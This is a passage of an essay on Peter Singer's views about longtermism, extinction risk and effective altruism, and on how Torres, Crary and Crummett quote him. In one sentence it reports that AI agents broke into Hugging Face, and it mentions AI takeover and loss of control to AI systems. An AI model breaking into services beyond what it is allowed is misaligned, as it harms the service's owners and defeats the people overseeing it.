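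Even so, a score of 1.1 means that people on average favoured donations to reduce AI risk. Jacomassi notes in *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* that Republicans and Democrats also gave fairly similar answers about AI but differed considerably over global health. When the other half of the respondents rated how important each cause was, farmed animal welfare, which Singer would put beside poverty, tied with climate change for last place.

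People can consider a danger serious without thinking of it as a cause for charity. Nuclear weapons ranked fourth of the ten causes for importance but tied for last for donations. Rethink Priorities suspects that people don't know of any charity that could reduce nuclear risk, and the same may be true of AI.

The word "longtermism" does seem to put people off. In *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, Elsey and Moss (2024) compared public responses to different names and descriptions, and longtermism consistently did poorly. Specific causes such as AI safety and preparing for pandemics were generally more popular than either longtermism or effective altruism. A movement that wants to be popular has good reason to avoid the word, but less reason to hide its work on AI.

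In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities also gave people who had never heard of effective altruism a short description that mentioned AI alongside poverty and factory farming. Fifty-seven per cent reacted positively and 7 per cent negatively. Nobody saw a version without AI, so it's unclear whether mentioning it reduced support for the movement, but it evidently didn't repel most people.

### "The Hinge of History"

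Singer makes his moral objection most clearly in his October 2021 column, which responded to a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Karnofsky argued that we could be living at the very start of the tiny sliver of time in which the galaxy goes from nearly lifeless to largely populated. Singer dated the start of that period to our ancestors' first use of tools, about three million years ago. It would end when our descendants, who might be digital minds, inhabited the whole galaxy. Their civilisation might then last for tens of billions of years. Karnofsky thought there was a good chance that the spread through the galaxy would begin this century. Parfit had similarly written in 2011 that we live during the hinge of history, though he allowed a few centuries for it.

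Singer considered whether this was just vanity, since in so vast a universe there must surely be other intelligent beings who will populate the galaxy if we don't. But we have seen no sign of them, which led the physicist Enrico Fermi to ask where everybody was. Karnofsky cited work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggesting that intelligent life is extremely rare and that we may be the only example in our galaxy. Singer conceded that Karnofsky's picture seems wild but could be true.

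Singer then asked what we should do about it. Karnofsky had drawn no ethical conclusion beyond urging people to take the stakes seriously. Singer cited Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism who then wrote as Phil Torres. Torres had argued that every present problem short of extinction seems almost trivial compared with a future on this scale, and that almost anything that improves our odds of survival starts to look justified. Singer gave the examples of Lenin and Stalin, who justified their crimes by Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, and the Nazis, who thought a "Thousand-Year Reich" was reason enough to exterminate or enslave people. He said he was not suggesting that anyone now defending the hinge of history idea would condone atrocities, but added that Marx had never imagined that a regime governing in his name would terrorize its people.

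Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction by means that also benefit people alive now and in the near future. If we are at the hinge of history, he thought, few things are more likely to steer events well than lifting people out of poverty and educating them, and this would be worth doing even if we are not. He had recommended much the same in his 2015 book, as something that people could agree on whatever they thought about unborn lives. In 2021 the advice was also a safeguard, because people who insist on means that help the living are less likely to sacrifice living people for the sake of the distant future.

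### Would the warning count against Singer's own causes?

After a member posted the column on the EA Forum, one reader objected that the same argument could have been used against Singer's own work on animals. Someone could have told the young Singer that if people realised how many billions of animals suffer on farms, they might use that to justify genocide. The reader said Singer would not have given up on animals for that reason, and thought that any moral view that ranks some problems above others can serve as an excuse for atrocities. The reader would instead judge a philosophy by whether it is sound and compassionate, and whether its followers disavow violence. As far as the reader knew, no prominent researcher on existential risk had publicly recommended violence.

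The objection succeeds against the bare comparison with communism and Nazism. But Singer could answer that the size of the stakes makes longtermism more dangerous than most rankings. If the future holds 10<sup>16</sup> lives, as in Bostrom's calculation, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million is worth a billion lives:

10<sup>16</sup> lives × 10<sup>-7</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup> lives.

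A leader who believed that calculation could defend a policy that killed hundreds of millions of people on the grounds that it slightly reduced the risk of extinction, and nobody could check whether such a small reduction had really occurred. Campaigners who compare malaria with factory farming don't multiply tiny changes in risk by a vast number of possible future lives.

Another reader suggested a different safeguard, which is to forbid atrocities on principle, whatever the consequences. Moral views with such a rule can still rank problems, so a longtermist could adopt it and keep the rest of longtermism. Singer can't adopt it without changing his own ethics. In 2019 he told Wiblin and colleagues that he would torture a terrorist's five-year-old daughter if that were the only way to find a nuclear bomb and save millions of people. He has to guard against disastrous calculations by being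 humble about the calculations themselves, a safeguard that works equally well for longtermists. He told Conversations with Tyler in 2023 that we should sometimes follow rules of thumb when we can't be sure of the outcome. He thought Bankman-Fried's mistake was to be too confident that he could get things right and to ignore basic rules such as not stealing clients' money.

A third reader argued that whether a view is true is a separate question from whether it is dangerous to publicize. If longtermism is true but open to abuse, its supporters should be careful how they present it, but the risk of abuse is no reason to reject it. This reader also complained that Singer's comparison with utopian ideologies was unflattering, since longtermism might equally belong with views that widen the circle of moral concern, the subject of Singer's own book *The Expanding Circle*. But Singer had not called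 longtermism false. He had conceded that the stakes might be as large as Karnofsky said, and his conclusion was about which means to choose.

Singer's advice about means is the weaker part of the column. The member who posted the column thought fighting poverty was extremely unlikely to reduce existential risk as much as targeted work such as AI safety research, and Singer had offered no argument that it would. It would be a coincidence if the best way to educate children were also among the best ways to stop an engineered pandemic. One reader suggested that inequality adds to existential risk and cited a mathematical model of how societies collapse, but a society can collapse without humanity dying out.

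Singer could drop that claim and keep the rule that the means should also help people now. The rule would then allow work on pandemics, which kill people in every century. It would also allow AI safety research if the danger might arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today and the research would reduce it. In 2018 Singer thought an AI takeover was 50 to 100 years away, so the rule would have seemed to exclude more work then than it does today.

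### Could concern for the future make people callous?

In May 2023 Singer expressed a milder version of the same worry. He said on Conversations with Tyler that encouraging people to ignore present suffering may make them more callous and the world worse in the long run. He wanted effective altruists to focus more, though not exclusively, on extreme poverty, animal suffering and climate change.

This argument should especially interest longtermists, because it concerns the long-term future they want to improve. A civilisation that survived but lost its sympathy for suffering might treat animals, and perhaps digital minds, terribly for a very long time. But Singer gave no evidence that thinking about the far future hardens people, and effective altruists show little sign of it. Their concern for animals grew over the same years as their concern about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas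 do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that, for each cause listed in the 2024 survey, at least half of respondents thought it should receive significant resources or more. Effective altruists are unusually altruistic, however, and a government or company that invoked the far future might behave differently.

### What Singer asked governments to do

Less than two weeks after telling the EA Forum that the movement overemphasised longtermism, Singer published a column urging governments to do much more to prevent extinction. It ran in the Oman Observer as *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (2024) and in the Bangkok Post as *Will humans survive the next 100 years?*. The column arose from a conference in Montenegro on 30 and 31 May 2024, which the Center for the Study of Bioethics had organised with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and the Hastings Center.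 Near the end, some participants decided that the dangers were so serious and so neglected that they should issue a public statement, and Singer was in the small group that drafted it.

The statement lists bioterrorism, climate change and a superintelligence not aligned with our values among the risks to human survival, and says that governments treat such risks with far less urgency than they deserve. It relies on Ord's estimates, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, that humanity has about a one in six chance of dying out within 100 years and spends less than 0.001 per cent of world GDP on reducing that chance. Singer reported that Ord had reviewed the one in six figure in July 2024 and kept it, while admitting that it was very rough. Ord thought that chatbots had taken AI in a less dangerous direction, because they are not agents, but that competition might lead developers to cut corners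 on safety. His point about chatbots soon became outdated, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face two years later.

The statement calls for affluent countries to invest "significant resources" in finding the best ways to reduce extinction risk, but doesn't name a sum. Singer mentioned Ord's suggestion of 1 per cent of world GDP and wrote that "it would be hard to argue that it is too much." That is about $1 trillion a year, roughly a thousand times what Ord thought the world was spending in 2020.

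The column is consistent with what Singer had just told the EA Forum. Governments, unlike a movement, don't need to attract recruits, and protecting their citizens from being killed is already part of their job. Spending 1 per cent of GDP also wouldn't make extinction anyone's overriding concern, which he had warned against in 2021. But Singer didn't repeat his 2021 request that the money go to measures that also help people now. His figures came from Ord, a founder of effective altruism whose work on extinction is the kind Singer didn't want as the movement's public face.

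## Do critics and defenders of longtermism report Singer's views correctly?

In the last sentence of "The Hinge of History", Singer recommended fighting poverty and educating people whether or not humanity is at a critical moment. A defender of longtermism quoted that sentence in August 2022 and a critic quoted it in April 2023, but each left out something that changes how it reads.

### A sentence that both sides quote

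The philosopher Dustin Crummett defends longtermism in *Living in the Hinge of History* (2022), an essay for the Prindle Institute. He thinks some people should be funded to work directly on making AI and biotechnology safe. But such useful work is limited, and many people lack the talent for it. For them, the best way to improve the far future may be to spread good values and build a more just society today. Crummett quotes Singer in support and says Singer may be right "to large extent".

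Crummett then uses the same idea to answer the charge that longtermism leads to fanaticism. Critics worry that if the future matters so much, longtermists might abandon the global poor, or excuse atrocities that made colonising space slightly more likely. Crummett calls this a common criticism, but he doesn't mention that Singer makes a version of it in the paragraph before the one he quotes.

The omission matters because Singer offered his advice as a limit on the means people should use, while Crummett turns it into a prediction that what helps people now will mostly help the future too. If the prediction is wrong, and a donor could do far more to prevent extinction by funding AI research than by funding schools, Crummett's answer to the charge of fanaticism would fail, but Singer's limit would still apply. Quoting Singer doesn't support the prediction either, because Singer gave no evidence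 for it.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) lists Singer among the advocates of effective altruism who are "fiercely critical of longtermism", and says he wants to redirect attention to suffering now and in the short term. But she quotes only his last sentence. In the sentence before it, Singer takes for granted that we will be trying to reduce the risk of extinction, so he was advising longtermists on how to pursue their aim.

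Crary also calls Singer sceptical that we live at a uniquely important time, but he considered one reason for doubt and then granted that Karnofsky could be right. She detects his impatience with the longtermist belief that an extra happy life makes the world better, but the column doesn't discuss that belief. In 2019 Singer said that anyone unsure about it has to give it significant weight.

These errors do little to weaken Crary's main argument, because she thinks Singer's alternative fails too. She argues that effective altruists add up wellbeing from a detached point of view, and that nobody can recognise injustices such as racism that way, without knowing the history behind them. Giving extinction a lower priority would not change this method, so her objection applies to Singer however critical he is of longtermism. She cites Singer and Jeff Sebo for the reply that effective altruists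 could in principle evaluate social movements too.

### What Torres takes from Singer on Bostrom

Émile Torres quoted Singer's response to Bostrom in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021), published in July, three months before the column. Bostrom had written that we must not "fritter" resources away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". In *The Most Good You Can Do*, Singer called this "harsh language" to use about donations to the global poor. Torres adds that the language makes perfect sense within Bostrom's framework, which Torres calls appalling.

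In that remark, Singer objects to Bostrom's wording. In the same chapter he recommended reducing the risk of extinction, within limits. Torres also attacks longtermists for wanting to replace humanity with a "posthuman" species, but Singer wrote in that chapter that it would not in itself be a catastrophe if other conscious, intelligent beings replaced us. On that question he is closer to Bostrom than to Torres, though the essay gives readers no reason to suspect it.

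In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres quotes Singer's explanation of Bostrom's assumption that a life is worth the same whether or not the person exists yet. Singer points out that, on this assumption, someone's death is no greater a loss than a failure to conceive a child, provided the two lives would be equally long and good. Torres comments that this makes sense if we are just "fungible value containers", meaning that one person can replace another without loss. The quotation shows what Bostrom assumes, but not that Singer objects to it, and Singer has some sympathy with the total view, which has the same implication.

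### How one opinion came to look like two

Torres's July essay also contains the argument that Singer later borrowed. Torres imagines a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>23</sup> people who might live if we colonised our cosmic neighbourhood. If the fraction is one in ten trillion, then

10<sup>23</sup> people × 10<sup>-13</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup> people,

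which is ten billion, so a longtermist should choose the people of the far future. Torres concluded that longtermists can dismiss almost any present suffering, and that their ideology has all the ingredients for a genocidal catastrophe.

In his column of 8 October 2021, Singer credited Torres with the point that longtermism can make current problems seem trivial and almost any means seem justified. The short summary above the column makes the point in nearly the same words but does not name Torres.

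Eleven months later, Torres (2022) quoted the summary as a worry of Singer's in *Selling "longtermism"*, a Salon article that warned readers about the publicity for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Torres used the quotation to support the claim that longtermism could be extremely dangerous if people in power took it seriously. Torres introduced Singer as one of the world's most prominent effective altruists and disclosed that the column "favorably cites my work". But Salon's readers could not tell that Singer had credited Torres with the worry itself, and they would naturally have thought that a leading effective altruist had reached the same conclusion independently.

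Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Suppose a good philosopher is three times as likely to raise a worry like this when it is sound as when it isn't. If two philosophers thought of it separately, the odds that it is sound would go up by a factor of nine, but if the second only repeated the first, they would go up by a factor of three. Singer's endorsement puts the factor somewhere between three and nine, since he presumably thought about the argument before repeating it.

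Anyone can check Torres's arithmetic without relying on either philosopher, but it is much harder to check whether people would act on such sums. A second source that only seems independent is therefore most misleading about how people would act.

Crary's article has a milder form of the problem. She credits Torres's essay "Against Longtermism", which appeared in the magazine Aeon eleven days after Singer's column, for the point that the stakes could seem to justify almost any means. She then presents Singer as another critic, but quotes him for something else, so she doesn't count the same point twice. Still, Singer's column drew on Torres, and Crary thanks Torres for helpful correspondence, so the three are less independent than they look.

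### Five summaries and the dated record

Crary comes close to saying that Singer rejects longtermism, and EA Forum readers complained about Singer's comparison with Nazism. The other three summaries below are misreadings that someone could support by quoting Singer selectively.

| Summary | Best remark in its favour | Remark that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Singer rejects longtermism | In 2021 he warned that it can provide a rationale for almost anything that helps us survive. | In 2024 he said, "I'm not against longtermism at all." |
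| He has turned against effective altruism | In 2019 he said that the movement had "moved too far" towards speculative long-termism. | In October 2026 he rejected "bad faith attacks" on it. |
| He dismisses AI risk as fantasy | In 2018 he thought AI able to take over was perhaps 50 to 100 years away. | The Center for AI Safety lists him as a signatory of its 2023 statement on extinction. |
| He likened longtermists to Nazis | In 2021 he cited the "Thousand-Year Reich" as a distant goal that people used to justify mass murder. | He added that he was not suggesting any present defender of the hinge of history idea would accept atrocities. |
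| He now ranks AI safety above poverty | In October 2026 he wrote that the movement "has been right for some time about AI". | The same post calls AI "one cause" among those effective altruists work on, and doesn't rank them. |

Whether Singer rejects longtermism depends partly on what the word means. Torres wrote in Salon that MacAskill considered a weaker and a stronger definition in 2019. MacAskill thought the stronger view was probably right but preferred the weaker definition, partly because it would appeal to more of the public, which Torres calls marketing.

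Singer's 2021 warning is mainly about the stronger version of longtermism. His 2024 remark fits the weaker version, since he explained it by saying that we neglect future beings. Crary says in a note that her argument applies to both versions and doesn't distinguish them. Treating them together is reasonable for her argument, but it makes Singer look more hostile to longtermism than he is.

Claims that Singer has turned against effective altruism are hardest to defend after October 2026. On 18 September, Torres (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* and warned that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring it billions of dollars. A month later, Singer described effective altruism as a movement he had helped to launch and said it had done more for the global poor and for animals than its attackers had. The two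 had agreed in 2021 about one danger of longtermism, but by 2026 they disagreed about the movement itself.

Some readers could make the opposite mistake on AI risk and take Singer for a leading alarmist. *More Everything Forever*, a forum post about a book critical of effective altruism, lists him among "the usual suspects" who signed the 2023 statement, along with Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. His signature shows that he takes the danger seriously, but not that he shares their priorities. His line "I am not an AI doomer" is also easy to misuse if it is quoted without the words that introduce it, "Despite these warning signs".

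The table oversimplifies the comparison with Nazism. One EA Forum reader objected to people who demonise longtermism by comparing it to the Third Reich, Soviet communism or white supremacy. Singer's column mentions the Nazis and the Soviet leaders but not white supremacy, a charge that appears in Torres's July essay. Singer's disclaimer fits his Marxist example better than his Nazi one, because Marx did not commit the crimes that others excused in his name. The Nazis did commit theirs, so including them made the passage easier to read as an accusation.

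Singer's conversation with MacAskill in 2026 could also give the impression that Singer has changed his priorities. They spoke on *Lives Well Lived*, the podcast Singer presents with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. In the extracts Singer published in his newsletter, he asks how MacAskill balances present problems against concern for future generations. MacAskill answers that we should work on both, and that extinction would be extremely bad because there would be no future at all.

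De Lazari-Radek, not Singer, asks about AI. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that AI will bring enormous change within five or ten years, and that it will automate research and development. He fears that humanity could lose control to systems with alien preferences, but he currently worries most that a few people could use AI to gain unprecedented power.

Singer doesn't say in these extracts whether he agrees with MacAskill. A defender of longtermism who cited them as Singer's endorsement would be citing MacAskill's views, and MacAskill also tells Singer that $5,000 can save a child's life. By publishing the case for worrying about AI, Singer suggests that he thinks it deserves a hearing, as he did in 2016 when he wrote about Bostrom's sparrows.

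### What can Singer's authority add?

Torres and Crary both draw attention to Singer's standing in the movement. He is a good witness to its early aims because he inspired the founders and met them at Oxford almost two decades ago. In October 2026 he recalled that those students "were trying to answer a simple question" about how to do the most good. If that was their aim, their early focus on poverty and animals doesn't show that later members betrayed it by working on AI. Those later members may have answered the question badly, but showing that takes evidence about AI and about what the money achieves.

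Singer's standing counts for less on evidence about AI, because he disclaimed any expertise on the subject in 2018 and again in 2023. Defenders who quote his 2026 praise therefore gain no more expert support than critics who quote his 2019 doubts. His later judgement relies on publicly available news about AI agents.

Singer's principles can be more useful in an argument than his opinions about AI, because readers can check what follows from the principles without trusting his judgment. In August 2019, for example, Oxford Political Review argued that Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which puts reducing existential risk first, should have particular force for consequentialists like Singer, who judge actions by their outcomes.
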